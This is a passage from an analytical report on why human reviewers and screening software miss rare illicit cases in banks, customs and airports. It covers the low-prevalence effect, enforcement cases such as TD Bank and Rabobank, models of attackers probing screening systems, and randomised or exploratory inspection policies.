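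Screeners did worse when the software framed a harmless object in a bag that had a knife or a gun elsewhere in the image. Those who got such misplaced alarms missed about eight percentage points more of the knives than those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. They recognised most of the false alarms as false, but some apparently stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame.

An alert that gives the wrong reason for suspicion could affect a bank's reviewers in the same way. NatWest's software flagged some of Fowler Oldfield's cash deposits as large cheque deposits, and an investigator who checked for suspicious cheques would have found none.

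### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers can become less vigilant even if they never see a score, because nearly everything they check is harmless. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by having people search for targets in a simulated baggage check. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

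Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. One is sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items. The other is the criterion, *c*, which measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. In the simplest model,

$$P(\text{target found}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

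where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reviewer with *d′* = 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 finds 84% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless items. If the criterion rises to 0.8, the same reviewer finds only 58% of targets, with false alarms on 4%. The reviewer is as capable as before but has become much readier to clear things.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that a shift in the criterion accounts for most of the effect. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "no target" (standardised effect −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, possibly because journals were less likely to publish weak results, so the true average shift may be smaller.

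In studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers also looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer.

How often weapons appear also affects professional screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners checked five sets of bags. They found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, where weapons were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

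People can also miss a particular kind of target because it rarely appears. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rare items, so reduced vigilance may not explain the whole gap. Either cause would help a criminal who uses an unusual method.

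Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no target" quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught most of these errors.

The effect is larger when people learn after each item whether they were right, because the feedback mostly confirms that clearing the item was correct. In some tasks, including checking whether two photographs showed the same face, the effect appeared only with feedback. Bank analysts seldom find out whether a customer they cleared was a criminal, which might protect them from the effect. But they usually know that nearly all alerts are false, and feedback seems to work by creating that same expectation.

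Reading a bank alert is also different from searching an image, so applying these results to banks involves some guesswork. But 2.9% of the invented bank's alerts were illicit, which is within the 2 to 5% range used in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed. After the criminals adapted, the bank's rate fell to 0.25%. The example assumed that reviewers would still act on 70% of the illicit alerts. If they acted on only 50% because such alerts had become rare, they would catch 25 cases instead of 35.

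### Do reviewers overrule software too often?

There is also evidence that some reviewers ignore good software. Huegli and colleagues cite several studies of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that students gained more from a detection aid than professional screeners did, perhaps because the professionals relied on their own judgment.

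*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the EU's main AI law, warns that measures against automation bias could make people discount AI systems too much and lose some of the systems' benefits. But it suggests that overcorrection may be better than undercorrection in human oversight, because the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

The consequences of overruling software depend on which verdict the reviewer rejects. Clearing a genuine alert lets a crime through, while investigating a case the software rated low-risk takes time and may inconvenience an honest customer. In the cry-wolf studies, people wrongly dismissed alarms. This is not evidence that reviewers challenge low-risk verdicts too often, and the same reviewer could be too sceptical of alerts and too trusting of clearances.

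When the fraud analysts could see the score, they let half of the fraud through, and 58% of the transactions they rejected were legitimate. General advice to be more sceptical of software would therefore be risky, because reviewers could dismiss more genuine alerts. A bank would do better to count how often reviewers approve transactions the software flagged and how often they reject ones it cleared, then recheck a random sample of both.

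Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, rather than letting the first screener decide. This is practical when the software's false-alarm rate is about 7%, as in their experiment, because a second search takes minutes. Banks already send every alert to a person, but that person has no similarly quick way to find out whether the alert is real, as a screener can by opening a bag.

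### Planted cases, hidden scores and second readers

Many airports already test screeners with planted images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software inserts stored pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners get feedback on how they did. Screeners therefore see targets more often, and managers can measure their performance. Banks that count every cleared alert as a false alarm lack such a measure.

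In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to the 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real Ts the students found, with almost no increase in false alarms.

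A second experiment, in which students looked for either a T or an O, showed a serious limitation. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. The researchers also swapped the letters, so the result doesn't depend on which was easier to find. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the target that was planted most often, and they did not inspect more of the display.

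A bank that planted only $9,000 cash deposits as test cases would probably train its analysts to find structuring but do little to help them find a corrupt gold dealer. Criminals who use a method the bank has never thought to plant would be no more likely to be caught. The bank could reduce this problem by varying its test cases and adding new methods as it learns of them. If it planted some transactions before the software scores them, it could also see which ones never reach an analyst.

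Hiding the score is supposed to make reviewers form their own opinion. In the two experiments with fraud analysts, accuracy was higher without the score in one and lower in the other. Both withheld the score entirely, so neither tested the more promising version, in which the analyst records a first judgment and then sees the score.

Hiding the score also slows analysts down. At the speeds Amarasinghe and colleagues measured, they would get through 35% fewer cases without it. If the invented bank's staff were fully occupied and found the same share of crime in each batch of alerts, they would catch about 272 criminal cases instead of 420. A bank could instead hide the score on a random sample of alerts, which would take little extra time and show whether its analysts decide differently without it.

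Second readers have a mixed record. If each of two reviewers independently acts on 70% of illicit alerts, at least one of them will act on 91%. But two people with the same training and expectations tend to miss the same things. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader did help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with a second reader.

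Simpler ways to make people search harder have mostly failed. Forcing participants to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Falsely telling people that they had missed targets reduced misses, but in a simulated mammography task, exaggerated feedback of this kind led participants to report too many cancers.

Having a second reviewer read every alert would roughly double a bank's review workload, but rereading a sample of cleared alerts would be manageable. The invented bank's reviewers closed about 20,000 alerts, 180 of them illicit. Rereading a random 5% would take about 1,000 reviews and find around six of the 180, provided that the second reader could not see the score or the first reader's decision, and was as good at spotting missed cases as the first reader was at spotting illicit alerts in general.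 The bank would find few of the missed cases this way, but it would get its first direct estimate of how much crime its reviewers were clearing.

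## What the cases share and where they differ

Rereading cleared alerts can find crime only in cases somebody has opened. At U.S. Bank and TD Bank, much of the suspicious activity never became an alert, and at Rotterdam and Toamasina the criminals had help from people inside the screening system. The table compares where screening failed in each case, what the criminals could have known about it, and how the failure came to light.

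| Case | Stage that failed | How criminals could have learned of it | Evidence that they knew | How the failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Caps kept alerts from reviewers | Trial and error | None | A new examiner had once worked at the bank |
| TD Bank | Software skipped most transactions, and staff turned away branch referrals | Comparing banks, trial and error, insiders | Strong for lax branch procedures, none for the software | Law enforcement investigated the launderers |
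| Rabobank | Analysts skipped alerts on "verified" customers | Trial and error | None for the list | A new executive warned the regulator |
| NatWest and Barclays | Software missed suspicious payments, and reviewers trusted a familiar explanation | Trial and error, talking to bank staff | Circumstantial | A security firm noticed the cash, and police investigated |
| Rotterdam and Antwerp | A selector cancelled inspections, and customs rarely scanned some importers | Insiders, hacked records | Strong | Police seized drugs and read encrypted messages |
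| Madagascar | IT staff steered declarations to lenient inspectors | Insiders | Strong, but mostly statistical | Researchers and an auditor studied the records |
| US disaster loans | Managers approved unopened files, and reviewers followed lax instructions | Trial and error, copying | Strong for repeated attempts, weak for copying between strangers | The Inspector General compared applications |
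| Bank-transfer scams | Reviewers believed coached customers | Hearing from victims what the bank asked | Good for coaching, weak for how scammers learn the questions | Victims complained |

Outsiders exposed most of these failures, but employees had often noticed them first. Staff at U.S. Bank, TD, Rabobank and NatWest raised concerns, and the port manager at Toamasina already knew that manipulation was common.

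### Five ways to learn what a system misses

Criminals can read published rules without any contact with a bank, and the practice of splitting cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold is good evidence that they do. Mexico's 2010 limits on dollar cash may be another example. After the limits were announced, cash deposits at Rabobank's Southern California branches increased greatly, according to JD Supra, as George Martin had forecast. But honest businesses also needed somewhere to deposit their dollars, and no one could have learned about the Verified List from the Mexican regulation.

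Regulators also publish the names of banks with weak controls. In September 2013 the OCC and FinCEN announced penalties of $37.5 million against TD. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank had failed to file timely reports on about $900 million in suspicious activity from a Ponzi scheme, despite numerous alerts. Da Ying Sze said he had tried many banks himself, though a launderer could have learned from the announcement that TD's controls were weak.

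Trial and error works best when failure has minor consequences and the result is clear. Disaster loan applicants had both advantages. A launderer risks losing the cash and learns much less from each attempt, because banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. Sze could see whether TD accepted his cash but not whether it had reported him. TD eventually reported about 70% of his activity but kept taking his cash for months.

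Insiders can explain the system or change its decisions. Sze may have had more inside help than his gift cards suggest. The IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* covers the guilty plea of Aquino, a former employee whose Midtown Manhattan branch handled more of the network's money than any other. He was an assistant manager and helped the network from about January 2019 to February 2021, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). An assistant manager would know which transactions the branch accepted but would have little reason to know which software rules head office had disabled. The Rotterdam selector and Madagascar's IT staff were more useful insiders because they controlled the screening itself.

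A criminal can also compare institutions by trying several and staying with the one that causes the least trouble. Suppose a launderer splits each month's cash equally between ten banks. Nine close the account after two months, and all the cash then goes to the tenth. After two years, the tenth bank has handled 93% of the money, although the launderer only ever knew which accounts were still open. TD's 73% share of the Sze network's money is therefore weak evidence that Sze understood the bank's controls. His own statement is much better evidence, though he also cared about fees and told employees that he was using personal accounts for business transactions because the fees were lower.

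The last way is to copy a method that has already worked. The rings that filed dozens of disaster loan applications from one template clearly copied their own successes. Copying between strangers is harder to show. Several organisations used TD accounts to move money to Colombia, and in 2021 alone customers made 675,570 withdrawals in Colombia from 12,227 accounts. The organisations may have copied one another, found the same loose card limits separately, or read about the method in a 2010 FinCEN advisory. Shared instructions or messages between the groups would help show which happened.

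The strongest evidence is for adversaries' use of insiders and published rules. Trial and error is well documented only for the disaster loans, the best evidence that launderers compare banks is one launderer's statement, and copying between strangers is mostly assumed. But this ranking partly reflects which methods leave traces. A bribe leaves payments, messages and a second person who can confess, none of which exist when a launderer notices that an account has stayed open.

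### Three kinds of joint blind spot

**No reviewer sees the case.** This happened with U.S. Bank's capped alerts, TD's unmonitored transfers and the loan applications that managers approved in batches. Better reviewers would have made no difference, and better detection alone can also fail. Suppose the invented bank from the first section lowers its threshold, so that the software flags a third more illicit transactions and a third more legitimate ones. Alerts rise from 20,580 to 27,440, but the staff can still read only 20,580. If they choose at random, they reach three quarters of the 800 illicit alerts, act on 70% of those and catch

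$$800 \times 0.75 \times 0.7 = 420$$

illicit transactions, exactly as many as before. The bank has to hire reviewers and lower the threshold together.

**The case reaches reviewers with a reassuring label.** At Rabobank the label was its list, at NatWest it was the relationship manager's assurance to investigators, and at TD it was a word like "jewels" in the other company's name, which led investigators to close alerts. Better software would have raised more alerts about the same customers, but staff would have closed those too because of the same label. Hiring more reviewers would have shortened the queue without giving anyone a reason to doubt the label. At NatWest, wrong clearances also caused the software to raise fewer alerts.

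**The adversary controls what the reviewer sees, or who reviews the case.** Scammers prepare the answers their victims give, and if a bank asks more probing questions, they may coach victims better. Port workers at Rotterdam moved drugs after customs had released a container. In Madagascar, better risk scores would mostly have sent more declarations to the same lenient inspectors, and random assignment failed once somebody could keep declarations out of it. The defender needs evidence that the adversary cannot arrange, such as the history of the account receiving a transfer.

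Sze benefited from all three at TD. The bank had disabled the rules on business cash, and some employees who were told to stop sending referrals took that as clearance. The bank's cash reports named the account holders, which hid his role from investigators. Only 20 of the hundreds of reports on the network's accounts contained any sign of him. Switching the rules back on would have fixed only one of the three problems.

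### Neglect, bribery and imitation

Some of the institutions did not want to find more crime. According to the Department of Justice, Rabobank knew that the Mexican cash its branches depended on was probably linked to drug trafficking. The department also records that U.S. Bank's former head of anti-money-laundering described the bank's program in 2013 as using "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the regulator. The executive who oversaw the program removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. By contrast, the judge found nothing deliberate at NatWest, and the SBA openly chose speed over checking.

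The legal labels exaggerate the contrast between the American and British banks. US prosecutors had to show that U.S. Bank and TD acted wilfully because the crimes require it, whereas the British offences did not require intent. The difference still affects the remedy, because a better test can help an honest bank find its mistakes, but U.S. Bank already had a good test and stopped using it. At such a bank, someone whom the managers cannot overrule needs to see the test results.

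Bribery was central at Rotterdam and probably in Madagascar. It also occurred at TD, but there is no evidence that anyone needed it to benefit from U.S. Bank's caps or NatWest's wrong labels. The Rotterdam selector charged 7.5% of the drugs' value, or $75 per $1,000, far more than the roughly 12 cents per $1,000 that Sze spent on gift cards. The selector risked a long prison sentence and could cancel an inspection that might have lost his clients the whole shipment. Sze was paying for service at a bank that would probably have taken much of his cash anyway. Weak controls may make bribes cheaper, although two cases are too few to establish this.

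The number of criminals also affects which defenses work. Three brokers accounted for about half of the losses in Madagascar, and Sze's network moved most of the money in TD's three main laundering cases. Removing one such group can prevent much of the loss, but a random check is unlikely to find it among millions of ordinary transactions. The disaster loans attracted so many fraudsters that convicting one ring barely reduced total losses, but random checks would have worked well.

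### What enforcement records leave out

Enforcement records contain only the failures that somebody found, which can badly distort comparisons. Suppose 100 criminal groups bribe insiders and another 100 probe for gaps. If police catch 30 of the groups that bribe insiders and three of the others, 91% of the known cases will involve insiders, even though only half the groups bribed anyone.

*The Varieties of Money Laundering and the Determinants of Offender Choices* (Riccardi and Reuter, 2024) discusses a similar problem. Criminal cases mostly show drug dealers using simple, routine methods, while journalists and politicians describe elaborate schemes by corrupt officials and white-collar offenders. This gap may exist because police can't detect sophisticated laundering, or because different offenders choose different methods. Sze's habit of carrying cash into a branch could therefore be typical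 of launderers in general or only of those who get caught.

The records are also biased in favour of institutions that never looked for their own mistakes. Much of the evidence against U.S. Bank came from its own tests and staffing memos, and prosecutors would have had less evidence against a bank that had tested nothing. The cases don't show how often similar caps or customer ratings do little harm, because prosecutors don't publish statements of facts about banks where nothing went wrong.

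### Facts agreed in a settlement

Most of the evidence about the American banks comes from settlements, in which prosecutors and the bank agree on the wording. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018) with Rabobank bars anyone speaking for the bank from publicly contradicting the agreed facts. Prosecutors alone decide whether a statement contradicts them, and if it does, the bank has two business days to repudiate it or face prosecution. Rabobank's later silence is therefore no evidence that the account is complete or fair. Employees can still dispute the facts in cases brought against them.

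There are also good reasons to believe these documents. The banks admitted damaging facts, often with their own emails as evidence. Rabobank's agreement protected it from further charges only for conduct it had fully disclosed, which gave it a reason to disclose more.

An agreed fact is stronger evidence when the party agreeing to it was in a position to know it. TD knew which rules it had switched off, so its admission is strong evidence. But its settlement also includes facts that the government obtained from third parties and described to the bank. TD could hardly have checked what Sze had experienced at other banks, so its acceptance of his statement is little further evidence that the statement is true.

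The other cases rest on different kinds of evidence. De Valk disputed the charges in a Dutch court, but the court had his messages and rejected his explanation. In Madagascar, researchers who were not party to any settlement published their method, along with the results that weakened their case.

### Do launderers choose banks by their controls?

Researchers have seldom asked launderers how they choose. Nazzari (2023), a criminology dissertation, lists 35 empirical studies of launderers' behaviour since 1990. Only four entries mention interviews with offenders, although some of the other studies may have included them. Nazzari found just five studies that compared how different kinds of offenders launder money. They compared methods, investments and the structure of criminal groups, among other things, and none, as Nazzari describes them, tested whether offenders preferred banks with weaker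 controls.

The existing interviews with launderers provide some evidence that they choose channels for their weak controls. For *Recent trends in money laundering*, Teichmann (2019) interviewed 50 launderers and 50 compliance and prevention experts about techniques used in Germany, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, then surveyed 200 compliance officers. He concluded that laundering need not be expensive and can even be profitable. *Money laundering through exchange offices* (2020) also draws on conversations with launderers and describes how they use currency exchange offices to get around compliance measures. But a researcher who asks people how they avoid controls will hear about avoidance, and won't learn how many others chose a channel because it was cheap or familiar.

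Other research suggests that convenience matters a lot. In *Money talks*, a study of organised crime in the Netherlands, Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2019) found that even online drug traffickers and phishing gangs changed at least some of their digital currency into cash. Nazzari cites evidence that most laundering stays within one country, and that offenders who send money abroad often prefer nearby or culturally familiar places. In *Are we looking from the right angle*, Nazzari and Jofre (2024) used 338 Italian investigations to study which countries launderers choose. Such data can't show how launderers choose between two banks on the same street, and exclude anyone the police never investigated.

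Nazzari argues that launderers have limited time and information, so they settle for an option that is good enough. If so, a bank can attract criminals without having the weakest controls, because a launderer whose first bank causes no trouble has no reason to keep looking. Sze may have been unusual in trying so many banks. Berry and Gundur (2024), in *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs*, distinguish four broad categories of launderer, whose roles depend on what the criminal business needs. Someone who moves large sums for others probably has more reason to compare banks than a dealer with a few thousand dollars to hide.

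Riccardi and Reuter include the strength of controls among the factors that may influence offenders, but they use case narratives to make the theory plausible and do not claim to test it. TD's experience could provide a test. In September 2019 its managers said that new safeguards at other banks were driving criminals to TD. A researcher who knew when each bank had introduced its safeguards could check whether withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose soon afterwards. A rise would be good evidence that launderers respond to controls, even if only by moving when a bank closes their accounts.

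## What models of probing and limited inspection show

Researchers can also use mathematical models to study how criminals respond to controls. They make assumptions about what an adversary knows and wants, then work out the adversary's best response to a screening policy. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, but they can help a bank or customs service decide which changes are worth making.

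### A model of airport prescreening

In the early 2000s, software at US airports chose which passengers would get a more thorough search. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, modelled this system. Every passenger goes through primary screening, which consists of a metal detector and an X-ray of carry-on bags. Passengers whom the software rates high-risk also go through secondary screening, a search of their clothing and belongings, and so does a random share of the low-risk passengers. The model has five main quantities:

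- *C* is the probability that the software rates an actual attacker high-risk.
- *r* is the share of low-risk passengers who get secondary screening at random.
- *p*₁ is the probability that primary screening alone stops the attacker.
- *p*₂ is the probability that secondary screening, which includes the primary checks, stops the attacker.
- *T* is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the attacker will go ahead.

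An attacker gets only primary screening if the software gives a low rating and the random draw picks somebody else, which has a probability of (1 − *C*)(1 − *r*). Otherwise the attacker faces secondary screening, with a probability of *C* + (1 − *C*)*r*. Multiplying each probability by the chance of getting through gives

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-C)(1-r)(1-p_1) + \big(C+(1-C)r\big)(1-p_2)$$

If the result is below *T*, the attack does not take place.

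### Does probing help the attacker?

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that terrorists could defeat profiling by taking harmless trial flights to find out which of them the software rated low-risk. Martonosi and Barnett replied that a trial flight can also show terrorists that they are rated high-risk.

In their example, primary screening stops a lone attacker 20% of the time and secondary screening 85% of the time. The software has a 60% chance of rating the attacker high-risk, the airport does no random searches, and the attacker wants at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial flight, the chance of success is

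$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 41\%$$

so the attacker goes ahead. A trial flight reveals the rating. If it is high, the chance of success is only 15% and the attacker gives up. If it is low, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%.

Probing makes the public safer here because it discourages some attacks that would have worked. It still helps the attacker, who avoids attempts not worth the risk. The result depends heavily on the numbers used. Only the top row of this table comes from the paper, and the others apply the same formula to different attackers.

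| Attacker | Success without probing | Success with probing |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker in the paper's example | 41% | 32% |
| Two possible attackers, rated independently | 41% | 51% |
| Lone attacker, but the software is better (*C* = 90%) | 0% (deterred) | 8% |
| Lone attacker who will accept a 10% chance of success | 41% | 41% |

A pair of attackers gains from probing because the software has a 64% chance of rating at least one of them low-risk. Martonosi and Barnett point out that such calculations treat the ratings as independent, but intelligence services may know that the two attackers are connected. If the software always gave both the same rating, that chance would return to 32%.

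Probing is therefore most likely to backfire on adversaries who have a lot to lose from a failed attempt and few people or accounts to probe with. The disaster loan fraudsters were in the opposite position because they could easily submit dozens of applications. A defender can make probing less useful by linking related applicants, which the Small Business Administration's duplicate check was supposed to do.

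Random searches only partly hide passengers' risk ratings from an attacker who probes the system. Attackers who get a secondary search cannot tell whether the software flagged them or they were chosen at random. But if high-risk passengers always get a secondary search, attackers who avoid one know that their rating is low. Banks are harder to probe this way because customers cannot see the banks' reviews.

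### When the attacker has a low-risk rating

Suppose the attacker has learned that the rating is low and will stay low. *C* is then zero, and with the detection rates from the example the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.80(1-r) + 0.15r = 0.80 - 0.65r$$

To push this below 25% with random searches alone, the airport would have to search more than about 85% of its low-risk passengers.

Chakrabarti and Strauss claimed that profiling was less secure than random searches, and the formula shows how that could be true. Suppose an airport can give 10% of passengers a secondary search. If it picks them all at random, an attacker succeeds 73.5% of the time. If it uses four fifths of the searches on passengers the software rates high-risk, only about 2% of low-risk passengers are searched, and an attacker rated low-risk succeeds 78.6% of the time. Profiling helps this attacker, who will probably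 get through under either policy.

Random checks do much more against someone who has to pass many times. Suppose a bank fully reviews 1% of transactions at random, and a full review catches a launderer 85% of the time. The chance of catching the launderer on any one transaction is 0.85%, but over *n* transactions it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0085)^n$$

This reaches 57% after 100 transactions and 92% after 300. The calculation is too optimistic if one good cover story satisfies every reviewer.

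### Why better basic screening can matter more

Martonosi and Barnett also calculated which improvement would stop the most attackers. If random searches are rare, the probability *Q* that screening stops an attempted attack is approximately

$$Q \approx p_1 + C(p_2 - p_1)$$

The calculation uses guesses of 20% for *p*₁ (the chance that basic screening catches an attacker), 50% for *p*₂ (the chance that secondary screening does) and 50% for *C* (the share of attackers the software identifies). These make *Q*, the overall chance of catching an attacker, 35%. The airport could raise *Q* to 40% by improving basic screening by five percentage points, provided that secondary screening improved by the same amount. Alternatively, it could improve only the extra searches in secondary screening by ten points, or improve only the software so that it identifies about 67% of attackers. Basic screening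 has the largest effect because every attacker goes through it, whatever the software's rating.

Deterrence could increase the benefit. In the researchers' model, *T* is assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. With *Q* at 35%, an attack has a 65% chance of success, which is enough for 80% of attackers, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.65 = 52%. Improving the checkpoint by five percentage points, to a *Q* of 40%, lowers that chance by ten points, to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

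This doesn't prove that airports should spend their money on basic screening, because a five-point improvement may cost much more in basic screening than in the software. The researchers stressed that nobody knew the true values, and they made no policy recommendations. Even the estimates of *C* varied widely. They cited a study that put it at 90 to 96%, but the software flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001. The extra scrutiny stopped none of them, partly because it did not cover the box cutters they carried.

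Banks often have more room to improve their basic screening than airports did. A low-risk airline passenger still walks through a metal detector, but 92% of transactions at TD went through no automated monitoring, so *p*₁ for them was close to zero. Some basic checks also cost banks very little, such as comparing every customer's cash deposits with what the customer told the bank to expect.

### Choosing which alerts to read

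A bank that can't read every alert has to choose which ones to read, and an adversary who knows how it chooses can exploit that. In an invented example, staff have time to read only one of two queues of alerts each day. A missed fraud costs £9,000 in queue A and £6,000 in queue B. If staff always read queue A, a fraudster who knows this commits the queue B fraud every day and takes £6,000 each time.

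Now suppose staff choose which queue to read at random each day, with a 60% chance of choosing queue A. The fraudster can expect 0.4 × £9,000 = £3,600 from fraud that goes to queue A and 0.6 × £6,000 = £3,600 from fraud that goes to the other queue. The bank has cut its expected loss by 40% without hiring anyone. It does not need to keep the 60% secret, as long as nobody can predict which queue staff will read on a particular day.

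Real systems have many types of alert, which makes the best policy harder to find. In the hospital model by Yan and colleagues, the auditor randomises between whole rankings of alert types and limits the time spent on each type. Their small test had four types and an average of 19 routine alerts. When the auditor had time for only two alerts, the best policy mixed four different rankings, with probabilities between 12% and 38%. When the auditor had time for eight, which is fewer than half of the average, the five attackers could together expect to lose by attacking, although this depended on the penalty the researchers chose.

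Tong and colleagues modelled attackers who adapt over time. The defender has a budget for investigating alerts, and the attacker has a budget for mounting attacks. Each type of attack raises certain types of alert with known probabilities and causes a known loss if the defender misses it. Harmless activity raises false alerts of the same types. If *N* alerts of one type are waiting, *S* of them come from the attack, and staff open *k* at random, they miss the attack with probability

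$$\binom{N-S}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

When 50 alerts are waiting and staff have time to check ten, they have an 80% chance of missing an attack that raised one alert and a 64% chance of missing an attack that raised two. A good policy therefore depends on how many alerts of each type are waiting, which a fixed ranking doesn't take into account.

There are far too many possible policies to list, so the method built up a small set in steps. Each side started with a simple policy that spread its budget evenly. Neural networks then learned by trial and error how each side could best respond to the other. The method added both responses to the set, calculated the best way for each side to mix its policies, and repeated these steps until neither side could improve much. This took fewer than 15 rounds and produced a set of defender policies with a probability for each.

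### How well the randomised policies worked

Tong and colleagues ran the fraud experiment on records of 284,807 card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. About 96 false alerts arrived every half-hour, and the simulated staff could investigate between 10 and 30. The randomised policy's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, which included Yan and colleagues' method and an even split of staff time between alert types.

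The best evidence against fixed rankings comes from an experiment with attacks on computer networks. Following the priorities built into Suricata, a program that detects intrusions, worked much worse than splitting time evenly between alert types. The randomised policy did about 50% better than the even split.

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) kept the same game but used a learning method that encourages more varied choices. On the same fraud data, the defender's losses were 20.5% lower than with the 2019 method when staff could investigate 10 alerts, 14.6% lower with 20 and 7.2% lower with 30. In the network experiment, losses were up to 30% lower. The method helped most when staff could investigate the fewest alerts, because a team that can investigate more of them gains less from choosing well.

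These gains also raise doubts about the earlier result. If the 2019 policy had been the exact solution to the game, no other policy could have done better against a perfect attacker. Either that policy only approximated the solution, or the simulated attacker in the later experiment was imperfect. Both papers used small neural networks and simulated attackers, so they support randomisation in general more strongly than any particular policy.

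*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies this approach to a similar contest over false data in systems that choose routes for vehicles, where the possible policies are again too numerous to list.

### Exploratory inspections at customs

Always inspecting the riskiest-looking cases also limits what the software can learn, even if no criminal knows the ranking. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether customs could avoid this limit by using some inspections to explore other cases.

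The study used several years of import declarations from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Customs there had inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers knew which declarations were fraudulent and how much extra tax was due. This let them simulate what would have happened with fewer inspections. In the simulation, they cut the inspection rate from 100% to 10% over several weeks, then kept it there for years. Each week the software chose which goods to inspect and learned from the results.

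The researchers compared two software systems. One used every inspection on the goods with the highest risk scores, while the other used 90% on these and 10% on goods picked at random. The table gives the extra tax each system collected, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Imports with fraud | Highest scores only | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
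| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The large gain in country T came mainly from what the software learned from exploratory inspections. The inspections themselves brought in only about 1% of the extra tax that the mixed system collected, but they covered 8,744 importers, and the software used the results to find similar frauds. The system without exploration selected the same number of goods for inspection, but from only 1,392 importers over five years. Among the goods that only this system selected, 5.9% were fraudulent, which is below the country's average, so customs could have done better by picking goods at random.

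One importer in country T had filed 59 declarations by August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system had inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud worth only $71 in extra tax. Afterwards, the software picked out the same importer's later declarations, including frauds worth $774 and $2,387. The mixed system inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional frauds, while the system without exploration inspected only 74 of them.

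Country T probably gained so much because its trade was changing. For example, a country that had supplied little of one category of goods in 2015 became the main source within a few years. In countries M and N, where the old patterns remained useful, exploration made little difference. On one year of artificial data, exploration reduced the share of tax collected from 30.3% to 29.1%.

### How much exploration is worthwhile?

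Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the experiment with different software and added a fourth country, C. They also tested a method called ADAPT, which changes the share of random inspections over time. Each week ADAPT measures how much the new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. It raises the share when the difference is large, and also adjusts it according to which shares have worked well before.

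The table shows the share of possible extra tax that each system collected in the last six months. The researchers chose the best fixed share of random inspections with hindsight, which a real customs service could not do.

| Country | Highest scores only | Best fixed share of random inspections | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28.8% | 37.7% (20% random) | 36.6% |
| T | 10.9% | 64.4% (10% random) | 56.5% |
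| M | 96.6% | 96.6% (none random) | 88.6% |
| N | 77.6% | 77.6% (none random) | 75.0% |

Exploration therefore cost money in the two stable countries, unlike in the earlier experiment. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the software was different and customs in country M inspected only 2% of goods rather than 10%. But they make it doubtful that exploration pays for itself everywhere. It works more like insurance, since customs cannot know in advance whether its country is like M, where ADAPT lost eight percentage points, or like T, where it gained almost 46.

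The benefit of random inspections can also take years to appear. In country C, inspecting only the highest scores worked best until 2018, when the mix with 20% random inspections overtook it. A manager who judged the random inspections after a year would probably have cancelled them.

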